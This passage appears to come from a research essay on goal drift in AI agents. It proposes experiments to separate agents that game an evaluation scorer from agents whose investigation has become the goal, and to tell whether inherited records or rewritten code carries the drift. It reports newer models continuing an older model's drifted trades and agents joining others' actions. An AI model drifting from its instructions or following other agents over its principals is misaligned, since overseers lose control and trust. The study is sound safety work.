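Testers could learn more by running an experiment in a sealed copy of the evaluation, giving new agents a complete and accurate description of the scorer at the start. Agents that wanted the score should use the description and stop investigating, while agents for which the investigation had become the goal would continue. The testers could also vary whether an agent sees the other agents' messages. Menon and colleagues found that some models continue a course of action that another model began, so some of the 700 may have joined because of what they read.

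### Inherited records and rewritten code

None of the agents in these tests and incidents modified itself. Their models stayed the same while the text in their context changed. Clearing that text should remove most of the drift, whereas a change to a program's code or parameters lasts until something reverses it. The results therefore can't show how often self-modification causes drift.

These tests are more informative about systems that pass notes or logs from one version to the next. A new model that takes over such records is in much the same position as the models that continued GPT-4o-mini's trades. Several of those models were newer and had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch, but they continued the drift when they took over its trades. Installing a better model in a self-improving system may therefore leave old drift in place unless someone also cleans up the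 records.

The trading tests could be adapted to find where the drift is stored. After each round of self-modification, researchers could run both the new version and the original with and without the accumulated records. If the new version drifts only when it has the records, clearing them should stop it. If it drifts without them and the original doesn't, the cause is in the rewritten code or the retrained model. Swapping the stated goal in each run would then show whether the new version still responds to its instructions.
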